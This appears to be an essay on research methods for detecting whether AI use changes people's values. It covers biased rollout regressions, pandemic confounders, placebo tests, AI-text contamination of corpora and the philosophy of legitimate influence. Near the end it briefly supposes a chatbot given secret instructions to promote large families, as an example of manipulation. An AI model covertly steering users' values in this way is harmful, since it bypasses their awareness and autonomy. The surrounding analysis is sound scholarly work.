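| Early region | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
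| Late region | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Between surveys 1 and 2, the early region rises by 0.02 SD more than the late one, which is the correct effect. Between surveys 2 and 3, the late region gains access, and a standard regression uses the early region as its comparison group. The late region rises by 0.02 SD, but the early region rises by 0.04 SD because its effect is still growing, so the difference is −0.02 SD. The regression averages 0.02 and −0.02, so its estimate of AI's effect is zero, although AI raised scores in both regions.

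If the effect had grown to 0.08 SD instead of 0.06, the regression would have given −0.01 SD, so AI would have appeared to lower the importance of independence. The mistake disappears if the effect arrives at once and then stays constant, but that is unlikely for values, which people may change only after years of using AI.

The solution is to use only places that don't yet have AI as the comparison group, and to report the effect separately for each length of exposure. In the example, this correctly gives 0.02 SD for the early region at survey 2. But by survey 3 both regions have AI, so no comparison group is left and the larger effect of 0.06 SD can't be estimated. Researchers studying AI will often face this limit, because the gaps between early and late access tend to last weeks or months, while values take longer to change.

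Early and late groups can also respond differently to AI. Estonia planned to extend AI Leap to vocational schools and new tenth-graders in September 2026, adding 38,000 students, according to e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*. The expansion is under way, according to a November notice on Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative* page. Vocational pupils could have served as a comparison group for the first seven months or so, but their values may already have been changing at a different rate. The effect on academic pupils might also be larger or smaller than the effect on vocational pupils. Governments that extend access in stages could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which schools go first and waiting at least a year before adding the last ones.

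## Ruling out social media, the pandemic and other causes

Unless a government or company gives people access to AI in a random order, researchers have to compare people who use it more with people who use it less, and rule out other reasons for any difference. Between the last values surveys before ChatGPT and the first ones after it, many countries went through a pandemic, a jump in prices and bitter elections, while short videos took over much of people's screen time. A study of personality change during the pandemic had the same problem. The broadcaster KQED reported that the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't lived through the pandemic, and that the move to online school and work, the attack on the US Capitol and the rise of the Black Lives Matter movement happened in the same years.

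### How far the pandemic moved values

Threats tend to make people care more about security, at least for a while. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* reviews a study of young Israelis, who valued security and tradition more, and self-direction and benevolence less, during the 2006 war with Lebanon. Finnish teenagers cared more about security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch (2024), in *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that such values returned to their earlier level within eleven days to five months.

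*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) draws on surveys of Australians that began in 2017. By April 2020, conservation values had become more important to them and openness to change less important. Openness had recovered by the end of that year, but self-transcendence had fallen. The changes were larger among people who worried about the pandemic, which makes the pandemic a likelier cause. The researchers' summary describes all the broad values as stable before 2020, while the University of Western Australia's *Personal values found to backflip during COVID-19* describes openness as already declining. If it was, part of its fall in 2020 would have happened without the pandemic.

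Results from other countries vary. The University of Salzburg's *Changing Values. The Rise in Conservatism in the Corona Crisis* (2021) reports that Austrians had become more conservative a year into the pandemic. In Slovenia, Potocan and Nedelko's *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (2023) reports that all four of Schwartz's broad groups of values fell during lockdown and then moved back towards their earlier levels, but it covers only 85 business students. Hannes and colleagues surveyed 1,328 German students in four rounds between January 2019 and January 2022. During the second lockdown, family became less important to the students and nature more important, but both changes later faded. Only freedom and independence remained more important than before.

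*Stability or change of public opinion and values during the coronavirus crisis?* (Reeskens, Muis and colleagues, 2021) compares the answers 1,281 people in the Netherlands gave to the European Values Study in 2017 with their answers in May 2020. How often people prayed and where they placed themselves between left and right hardly changed. Trust in parliament and government rose, and people became more likely to put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in decisions. This shift in priorities was about 0.2 standard deviations of people's individual changes.

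The pandemic therefore seems to have moved some values by as much as the AI effects that surveys could detect, and many of those values later moved back. Suppose security became 0.15 SD more important in 2020 and was back to normal by 2026. A country surveyed in 2018 and 2026 would show no change, but one surveyed in 2021 and 2026 would show a fall of 0.15 SD, which an analyst might wrongly attribute to AI. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the direction of the change, because a fall in conservation values such as security is part of the shift towards personal focus that Rahman and colleagues looked for after AI conversations. That shift also includes a fall in self-transcendence, which Daniel and colleagues observed before ChatGPT existed.

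A baseline from 2022, like the UK's World Values Survey, avoids much of this problem. *The Values in Crisis Project* (Welzel, Boehnke and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel that began with about 2,000 people each in Germany and the UK in spring 2020 and ended between February and April 2022. Surveying the same people again would show how their values have changed since the pandemic's last phase, when almost no one used AI.

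### Shocks that reach everyone

Few shocks affect AI users and non-users equally, so researchers should compare people whom the shock hit equally hard and who differ in their use of AI:

| What changed | When | Whom it affected most | Whom to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pandemic | From 2020 | Pupils, people who fell ill, people who worked from home | Users and non-users with similar experiences of it |
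| Inflation | Peaked in many countries in 2022 or 2023 | Tenants and people on low incomes | Users and non-users with similar incomes and housing costs |
| Wars in Ukraine and Gaza | From 2022 and 2023 | Nearby countries, people with relatives there | Users and non-users in the same country with similar family ties |
| Elections and arguments over migration | Differs by country | Committed supporters of either side | Users and non-users who supported the same party before 2022 |
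| Short-video platforms | Spread rapidly from about 2020 | Teenagers and young adults | Users and non-users of the same age with similar viewing habits before 2022 |

Researchers should match people on what they were like before AI spread. If a chatbot changed which party someone supports, comparing people who support the same party in 2026 would hide part of its effect.

Short videos are the hardest of these causes to separate from AI, because both spread fastest among young people, who use them on the same phones. Few surveys from 2020 or 2021 recorded both viewing habits and values.

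### People who were already changing

Comparing people with their own earlier answers doesn't rule out the effect of an event that both leads someone to use AI and changes their priorities. A woman who leaves her husband may start asking a chatbot for advice and also come to value independence more, even though the chatbot didn't cause the change.

Survey teams can ask about events such as divorce and adjust for them. With a panel, they can also compare people who started using AI in 2024 with people who started in 2027, using only data from before 2027. Both groups eventually chose AI, so they are probably more alike than users and people who never use it. The comparison would still fail if divorce was the reason people started in 2024 rather than later.

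### Which came first

Values may also affect AI use directly. Someone who has come to value independence may prefer to ask a chatbot rather than her parents. No panel study seems to have tested whether values affect AI use, but one has tested whether loneliness does.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The answer about direction depended on how the researchers measured loneliness:

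| Measure | Did it predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict a worse score later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that feelings of isolation shift more easily than people's stable sense of how connected they are. That is plausible, but the panel may also have missed a small effect on connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

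People can take up a chatbot in a week, but their values may take years to change. A one-year panel could therefore easily detect an influence of values on AI use and miss an equally real influence of AI use on values. A values panel needs to run for longer than that.

The order of events also becomes hard to establish when a study measures use and outcome at the same time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) relates people's well-being at the end of a study to their chatbot use at that point, adjusting for their earlier well-being. To check whether the timing mattered, its researchers simulated use during the study as

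use in between = w × use at the start + (1 − w) × use at the end + random error.

Greater use went with lower well-being at every weight w tested. But any mixture that includes use at the end still has the original problem, because people who became unhappy and then turned to chatbots would also have higher simulated use.

An experiment can rule out other causes by assigning AI use at random. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Loneliness rose among those assigned to AI, and they ate dinner alone more often. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and is strong evidence that personal AI use can make people lonelier. It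 doesn't rule out that lonely people also seek out chatbots, or show how these conversations affect people who choose to have them.

The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, also includes a plan to compare participants' existing AI use with their loneliness before assigning anyone to a group. A values trial should make the same comparison for values. If existing users differed from non-users by 0.30 SD on some value, and randomly assigned use had an effect of 0.05 SD, researchers would have some idea how misleading the survey comparison was, though a month of assigned use isn't the same as years of chosen use.

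### Looking for an effect where there should be none

Researchers can also run their analysis where AI could not have had an effect. If they find one anyway, something is probably wrong with the method. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, sort these placebo tests by whether they alter the outcome, the treatment or the population. A false start date is one way to alter the treatment:

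| What the researcher alters | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How often people wear a mask when ill | Users changed differently from non-users |
| Start date | Pretend that ChatGPT came out in 2014 | Future users were already changing faster |
| Population | Study only people who have never used AI | Those who resemble users in age and education changed more |

A good placebo outcome responds to the suspected rival cause but not to AI. Mask-wearing, for example, would show whether users and non-users were recovering from the pandemic at different rates. Outcomes that AI can't affect are hard to find, since people ask chatbots about almost everything, so researchers may have to settle for ones that AI should barely affect. The test on people who have never used AI has a similar flaw, because a warning sign could mean either that there is a hidden cause or that people who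 resemble users are also more exposed to AI indirectly.

In the Dutch panel, support for gender equality rose by about 0.28 SD between 2017 and May 2020, judged by whether people thought families suffer when women work full-time. That is more than the shift towards order and stable prices on the same scale, and the pandemic isn't an obvious reason for it. A change across those years is therefore weak evidence of a pandemic effect.

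A trend that began before chatbots can look like their effect if the data start too late. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 a year between 2005 and 2019. If that decline continued, a researcher whose data began in 2022 might blame chatbots for it.

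Passing an imprecise placebo test can mean little. Suppose users' belief in independence rose by 0.10 SD more than non-users', with a margin of error of ±0.08, while their score on the placebo outcome rose by 0.06 SD more, with a margin of ±0.10. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 0.04 SD with a margin of about ±0.13, so bias could account for the entire effect. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) discusses Miha Gazvoda's proposal to use placebo results in a statistical model that corrects the main estimate and its uncertainty. Researchers should also choose their placebo tests in advance, because anyone hoping for a positive finding has a reason to report only the tests that found nothing.

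### An effect that shrinks

Suppose a panel study surveyed 2,000 AI users and 2,000 non-users in early 2014, early 2020 and early 2026. In 2026, users rate independence 0.37 SD higher than non-users do. They already rated it 0.20 SD higher in 2020, before any of them used a chatbot, so the gap grew by 0.17 SD between 2020 and 2026.

But three-quarters of the users worked or studied from home during the pandemic, compared with a quarter of the non-users. Separating the two groups gives these changes since 2020:

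| | At home during the pandemic | Not at home |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | +0.28 SD (1,500 people) | +0.10 SD (500 people) |
| Non-users | +0.20 SD (500 people) | +0.02 SD (1,500 people) |
| Difference | 0.08 SD | 0.08 SD |

More than half of the apparent effect came from the pandemic. The researchers then test a false start date and find that, within these groups, future users' scores had already risen 0.03 SD more than non-users' between 2014 and 2020. If that trend continued, subtracting it leaves an effect of 0.05 SD.

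Half of the users had not yet started using AI when they took a short extra survey in early 2023. Their scores had already risen by 0.02 SD more than the earlier trend predicted, so their AI use can't have caused that rise. If the other users' scores also rose by this much for reasons other than their AI use, the effect of AI use is 0.03 SD.

As a placebo outcome, the survey also asked how much independence had mattered to respondents' parents when the respondents were growing up. Those past values can't have changed, yet users' answers rose by 0.02 SD more than non-users'. Perhaps users had come to understand the word "independence" differently.

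| Comparison | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Users and non-users in 2026 | 0.37 SD |
| Their changes since 2020 | 0.17 SD |
| Among people with similar pandemic experiences | 0.08 SD |
| Beyond the earlier trend | 0.05 SD |
| Excluding the rise before people used AI | 0.03 SD |
| Beyond the change in the placebo outcome | 0.01 SD |

The corrections also make the estimate less precise. If answers correlate at 0.7 between waves, the margin of error is ±0.05 SD for the simple difference in changes and about ±0.10 SD once the researchers subtract the earlier trend. These data contain no good evidence that AI has an effect, but the researchers haven't shown that it has none.

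### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can't test for a cause they haven't measured, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. A hidden cause would create a false effect equal to its effect on independence times the difference in how common it is among users and non-users. Suppose the researchers in the example had stopped at the statistically significant effect of 0.08 SD, and 30% of users and 10% of non-users had recently moved to a new city. Moving would have to raise independence by 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4 SD to explain the whole result. Readers can then judge whether an effect that large is believable.

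Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, offer a more general measure, the robustness value. It compares a hidden cause's links with AI use and with the outcome, each expressed as the share of the remaining variation that it explains. With t as the estimate divided by its standard error, and n as roughly the number of people,

f = t / √n, and robustness value = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

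Here t is about 2.8 and n is 4,000, so f is 0.045 and the robustness value is about 4.4%. A hidden cause that explained 4.4% of the variation in both AI use and changes in people's values would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero. Its correlation with each would be only about 0.2. A hidden cause that explained 1.4% of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

Researchers have to judge whether such a cause exists, and they can use the strongest cause they measured as a benchmark. In the example, being at home during the pandemic explains 25% of the variation in AI use but only about 1% of the variation in how people's values changed. A hidden cause with similar links to both would matter a good deal, because a very strong link with AI use can make up for a weak one with values.

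### What counts as AI

These tests require researchers to separate AI from rival causes, which is hard to do with social media. Short-video feeds are AI systems that predict what will keep each person watching, and many of the videos are now made by AI. Social apps also contain chatbots.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a study of social media and depression has a hidden confounder if it ignores how AI ranks people's feeds. It also notes that one person's use of AI can change what appears in her friends' feeds. On this view, AI affects people partly through social media, so researchers who adjust for social media as a rival cause may remove some of the effect they are trying to measure.

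Suppose, purely for illustration, that since the last survey stand-alone chatbots had raised the average importance of independence by 0.03 SD, chatbots inside social apps by 0.01 SD and ranked feeds by 0.05 SD, while AI-made posts had lowered it by 0.02 SD. Suppose also that AI had made a fifth of adults fear for their jobs, and that each of them came to value independence 0.3 SD less, which lowers the average by 0.06 SD. If these effects simply add up, "the effect of AI" could be any of the following:

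| What counts as AI | Effect on independence |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone chatbots | +0.03 SD |
| All chatbots | +0.04 SD |
| All generative AI people encounter | +0.02 SD |
| Generative AI and ranked feeds | +0.07 SD |
| All of these and AI's effect on jobs | +0.01 SD |

None of these answers is wrong, but studies that use different definitions could seem to contradict each other. A study of generative AI can treat ranking as a rival cause. A study of whether people are losing influence over their culture might well count it as AI, but would then need a baseline from before ranked feeds, not just from before ChatGPT.

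If someone now talks to a chatbot in the evening instead of watching videos, her AI use has reduced her viewing. Researchers should therefore adjust for how much people watched before 2022 rather than how much they watch today.

### Values can change through work

AI can also change the values of people who never talk to it. A translator whose clients switch to AI may start to care more about security. Economic trouble seems to affect values, as it did among young Europeans after the financial crisis. Hannes and colleagues describe an Italian study that found no average change in broad values between summer and November 2020, but did find that people's economic status predicted how their conservation values changed.

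Researchers need to measure exposure to AI's effect on jobs separately, for example by how much of an occupation's work AI can do, as in the study of automation and religion. They also need to predict separately how that effect would change values. Chatbots might encourage ambition while insecure work makes people more cautious, and the two effects could cancel out in a national average. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not separate these effects, because people who lose their jobs may start using chatbots to write job applications. Their greater concern for security would then look like an effect of the chatbot.

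To isolate how AI's effect on jobs influences values, researchers could compare people who don't use chatbots in occupations more and less exposed to AI. To study the influence of chatbot use without most of the job effect, they could compare retired people who use chatbots with retired people who don't, though some retired people will worry about their children's jobs.

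## Tracking values in text when machines write much of it

Surveys reach most countries only every few years, but people publish text every day, and archives of it go back long before ChatGPT. Text could show when a shift in values began, or what happened between two survey waves. Until recently, researchers could also assume that people had written the text.

### How researchers read values from text

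The simplest method is to count words. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, use a version of it to place Reddit comments between left and right. They weighted each phrase by which party used it more in speeches to the US Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" moves a comment's score towards the Democrats and "gas prices" towards the Republicans. With a word list like this, a change in the topics people discuss can look like a change in their views. When petrol becomes expensive, for example, more people mention gas prices, whatever their politics.

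A second method uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Wang and colleagues averaged the positions of a comment's words and measured hostility by how close that average was to "hate". In earlier tests, this method agreed with experts 74% of the time on whether a comment was hostile. Researchers can also train embeddings on each decade's books and check whether "child" has moved away from "obedient".

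The third method is to have a language model read each text and name the values it expresses, as Anthropic did with Claude's conversations. Unlike a word list, a model can handle irony and negation, but its labels may reflect its own values. If a woman writes that she turned down a job abroad because her father asked her to stay, one model might label this as care for family and another as conformity. If researchers code texts from 2020 with one model and texts from 2026 with its successor, a difference between the models will look like a change in people. They should use the same stored version for every year, hide the dates from it, and compare its labels with those of readers from the country being studied.

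All three methods need checking against surveys. For word lists and language-model coding, researchers can give the writers a values questionnaire and see whether those whose texts score high on security also rate it highly. Embeddings describe a whole collection of texts, so they have to be compared with a population average. If "child" and "obedient" move apart in the embeddings of a country's newspapers, fewer people there should be naming obedience as an important quality in children. Wang and colleagues compared their political scores with those of seven other programs and found positive but modest correlations. Comparing the scores with the writers' own survey answers would have been a better test.

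Writing also changes over time without AI. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) examined 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. Slightly more than half of the change over time was explained better by the author's year of birth than by the year of publication. Authors' writing changed less as they aged, so much of the change came from new authors replacing old ones. The study measured how people wrote fiction and did not measure values directly, but it suggests that a sudden shift among writers of all ages would be unusual. Such a shift could occur if writers of all ages started using the same software.

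### When the mix of writers changes

If machines write a share p of a collection of texts, then

observed average = (1 − p) × human average + p × machine average.

Suppose the machine-written share of text, p, rises from 0 to 0.3, and machine text scores 0.5 higher on some value than human text did at the start. As with questionnaires completed by AI, the false shift is the share times the gap, or 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The mixture can also hide a real change. If the score of people's own writing fell by 0.2 over the same period while the score of machine text stayed the same, the observed average would change by only 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.01.

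Machine text can score very differently from human text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, scored English-language websites for positive sentiment. Those that a detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted averaged 0.70, and the others averaged 0.34. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were in the first group. Weighting the two averages by their shares gives new websites an overall average of 0.47, which would be more than a third higher than the average for the human-written ones.

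The formula treats human and machine text as separate, but many texts mix the two. Someone who drafts a letter and has a chatbot polish it may still be expressing her own view. The machine average also depends on what people ask for. AI-written pages might be cheerful partly because many of them are advertisements, which were cheerful before AI wrote them.

### How much text machines write

Most estimates of p come from detectors, which are programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so

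flagged share = p × share of AI text caught + (1 − p) × share of human text wrongly flagged.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on more than 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They used pages collected before 2022, when AI text was rare, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and texts of known origin to estimate how often the detectors catch AI text. They then estimated the AI-generated share, p, together with both error rates, so that uncertainty about the detectors would widen the margin of error on p. For August 2026, they put p at about 24% (22.9% to 24.4%). The share was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages without any English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses.

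Those margins are probably too narrow. In tests on languages other than English, the main detector caught only 36% of AI text, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests did not cover. The second detector was barely better than chance on real web pages. The model also assumes that the detectors' accuracy has stayed the same since 2022. If newer AI text is harder to detect, p has grown faster than estimated.

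Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, applied the same main detector to English pages from the same web archive and flagged only 10% in July 2026. They did not correct for detector errors. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human text and caught 72% of AI text, the true share would be (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to have caught only about 28% of AI text. They flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, while Visokay and colleagues' detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so they may have used a stricter cut-off.

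Researchers studying what people write this year need to know the machine-written share of new texts, which is higher than the share of all texts. Bestvater and colleagues flagged more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. But according to Pew Research Center's account of the methods, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that 9.1% were partly or fully AI-generated. They used a commercial detector from Pangram, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, but an independent test found that it wrongly flags very little human text. The share was 28% for weather reports, 5% for religion and 4% for war and conflict, so a study of religious values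 would face less contamination than the overall figure suggests. Opinion articles matter more for values than weather reports, and at three leading newspapers the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion articles, compared with 0.7% of news articles.

**Science.** Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated AI use without a detector by tracking words that became more common after ChatGPT. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the AI-assisted share would be (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%. Many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it, so the true share must be higher. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore used sets of words so large that nearly every AI-assisted text would contain at least one, which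 gave estimates of 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

The 89% is the share of papers with some AI-assisted writing, not the share of their text. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Researchers who score passages should use the share for passages. The choice of word set can also change the estimate substantially. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the same method gives 72% or 81% for 2026, depending on which half of the data is used to set the threshold.

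Between April and June 2026, Pangram classified 41% of LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words as fully AI-generated, along with 29% on X and 13% on Reddit, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. For shorter posts, the shares were 30%, 9% and 3%. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* explains that the posts were ones seen by users of Pangram's browser extension who had agreed to share what they saw. People who install an AI detector may not read the same things as everyone else. Detectors also need a fair amount of text, so nobody has a good estimate for one-line replies.

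Estimates of how much text is AI-written also depend on the detector's cut-off. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied long comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those that its detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written. Lowering the cut-off to 95% doubled the estimate.

### Political arguments before and after ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. Comments by left-leaning authors moved 0.003 further left on a scale from −1 to 1, and comments by right-leaning authors moved right by about the same amount. Most comments score close to zero, so this shift was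 enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly on both sides.

The researchers repeated the analysis as if the release had come one year, six months or three weeks earlier. They chose the three-week date to test for an effect of the midterm elections. None of these tests showed growing polarization, but they can't rule out the effects of events after the release, such as the fight over electing a Speaker of the House in January 2023.

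The way the study classified authors raises a more serious doubt. It counted people as left- or right-leaning according to their comments from June to November 2021, and the "before" period of the comparison year was September to November 2021. Some people therefore counted as left-leaning because they happened to write unusually left-leaning comments that autumn. Their comments would tend to move back towards the centre in the winter, which is regression to the mean again. Here are invented scores for such a group, whose usual score is −0.003 and never changes:

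| | September to November | December to February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, used to classify them | −0.006 | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| 2022–23, when ChatGPT came out | −0.003 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Apparent effect of ChatGPT | | | −0.003 |

ChatGPT seems to have moved the group left, and it would seem to have moved a right-leaning group right in the same way. This apparent shift would be largest among people who comment rarely, since an average of a few comments is less reliable. Wang and colleagues found most of the polarization among infrequent commenters, and attributed it to their greater use of AI. When the date was moved six months earlier, infrequent commenters seemed to become less polarized. Regression to the mean would predict that too if the comparison was again with the same months a year before, because the classification period would then overlap with the "after" months. Classifying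 commenters only by their comments from before September 2021 would remove the overlap.

AI-written comments alone are unlikely to explain the shift. La Cava and colleagues found that at most 1.28% of long comments in r/politics were AI-written in any month. To move the average by 0.003, those comments would have to be 0.003 / 0.0128 = 0.23 points more extreme than the rest. Wang and colleagues' example of an AI-written comment scored 0.053.

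The fall in hostility and toxicity doesn't have the same problem, because the study didn't classify people by how hostile they were. But machine-written comments mixed in with human ones could account for much of the fall in toxicity. The average comment scored 0.173 for toxicity, so if 1.28% of comments were machine-written and scored zero, the average would fall by 0.0022, close to the measured fall of about 0.002. La Cava and colleagues also found that AI-written comments in discussion forums expressed less conflict than human ones.

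Wang and colleagues report that hostility fell even among comments they classified as human-written, and they suggest that AI had made the forum's users more polite. They also found that comments they labelled AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. But they gave that label to the 30% of comments with the lowest detector scores, whatever the real share was. Even if the real share were twice La Cava and colleagues' highest figure, fewer than one in ten of the labelled comments would be AI-written, so the echoing result mostly describes people whose style resembles a machine's.

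Wang and colleagues warn that their data show only what people posted, which may not match what they believed. Someone may have a chatbot write a more partisan comment than they would usually post without having become more partisan.

### Borrowed words

People may also pick up AI's vocabulary and use it when they write or speak without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues cite Yakura and colleagues (2024), who found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release. Some of them may have been reading from scripts that AI helped to write, so unscripted conversation would be better evidence. Other people avoid words that now sound like a chatbot, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which tendency is stronger. Either one would bias their estimate, because a scientist who has picked up these words counts as an AI user, and an AI user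 who removes them may be missed.

AI writing style also changes. Among web pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that the use of typical AI words rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024. The rate was still 26 two years later, although the share of pages they flagged had more than doubled. Dashes became about twice as common over those two years. A list of AI words from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to AI text in 2026.

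The list includes "fostering", "enduring" and "valuable", words that might also appear on a list meant to measure care for others or respect for tradition. A researcher measuring values with such a list could mistake a change in style for a revival of tradition.

Even people who do adopt the words may not adopt the values. "Delve" expresses no view about how to live. "Healthy boundaries", which Claude stressed when people asked for relationship advice, is more suggestive of a change in values. But a woman who used to say that her brother should stop ringing at midnight may now say that he needs to respect her boundaries, and still want the same thing. To find out whether her priorities have changed, researchers would have to look at what she chooses when family and independence conflict, or give her a questionnaire. AI advice could also have changed her priorities without giving her any new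 phrases.

### Getting back to what people think

Deleting the texts that a detector flags removes only part of the false shift. Suppose machines write 30% of a collection, and the detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. After the deletions, 11% of the remaining texts are AI-written. With a gap of 0.5 between AI and human text, the false shift falls from 0.15 to about 0.06. The deletions may also remove more of some groups' writing than others'. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users, though some of those posts may have been AI-written.

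The other remedies each leave a different gap:

| Remedy | What it solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Verified human text | Removes machine-written text | Few people verify their writing, and they may be unusual |
| Live, unscripted speech | Makes AI help unlikely | Borrowed phrases, and few comparable recordings from before 2022 |
| Following the same authors | Removes changes in who is writing | The same people may start using AI |
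| Estimating p and the human average together | Uses all the text and carries the uncertainty through | Needs a good estimate of the machine average |

Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof that a person wrote a text, which would help future studies but not studies of text already written since 2022. Following the same authors over time worked well when people wrote their own texts. Russell and colleagues also followed a smaller set of reporters over several years, and the reporters' detected AI use rose from almost nothing before 2023 to over 40% on average in 2025. A reporter's articles could therefore change because she started using AI, even if her views stayed the same.

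Joint estimation extends what Visokay and colleagues did for p to the human average. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

human average = (observed average − p × machine average) / (1 − p).

The answer is very sensitive to p. Suppose the observed average has risen by 0.15 and machine text scores 0.5 above the original human average:

| Assumed p | Estimated change in human writing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.06 |
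| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 |

Published estimates for English web pages in the summer of 2026 differ by more than this, so researchers could conclude that people's values had moved in either direction. They should report the result for the whole plausible range of p. They also need to measure the machine average on the same kind of text, for example by having the models in use at the time write on the same topics.

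A small amount of speech from known people may be more useful for tracking values than millions of web pages. In every wave, survey teams that still send interviewers could record some respondents talking for five minutes about a hard decision. They would then have unaided speech and a values questionnaire from the same person. They could test each method of inferring values from language against the questionnaire, and see whether people who had started to talk like a chatbot had also changed their priorities.

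## Judging whether a shift shows disempowerment or legitimate influence

If researchers showed that AI had made a country's people value independence more, they still wouldn't know whether the change was bad. Teachers, novels and years abroad also change people's values, and few people want protection from them. A chatbot may have changed its users' values by giving them good reasons. Autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, doesn't require people to form their values alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy have tried to show that it is compatible with close ties to others.

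Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A chatbot that talked its users out of every doubt about their present way of life might prevent legitimate changes. On her account, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, so people who disagree about the worth of independence could still agree on whether someone had come to value it in an acceptable way.

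### Tests of legitimate influence

One test is whether the change responds to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes theories under which people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. Suppose a chatbot shows a man how little he has saved, and he starts to care more about security. He passes the test if remembering a forgotten pension would have made him care less about it again. But people disagree about what counts as a reason. A monk and a banker may both be thinking clearly even though only the banker sees a higher salary as a reason to move abroad. Some theories avoid this problem by requiring only that people can assess their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires. But a man who reasoned carefully from a chatbot's false figures would meet that requirement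 too.

Under other theories, people govern themselves if they endorse their motives on reflection. In the strictest versions, it doesn't matter where the motives came from, so an addict who has no objection to his addiction still governs himself. A thoroughly indoctrinated person would too, so endorsement is a poor test on its own. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that all theories of this type have difficulty accounting for certain kinds of people, and need to separate two forms of endorsement.

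An influence may also be suspect because it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a definition of manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A chatbot with secret instructions to promote large families would be manipulative under this definition. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure can be manipulative even when everyone notices them, and people pick up harmless tastes from friends without noticing.

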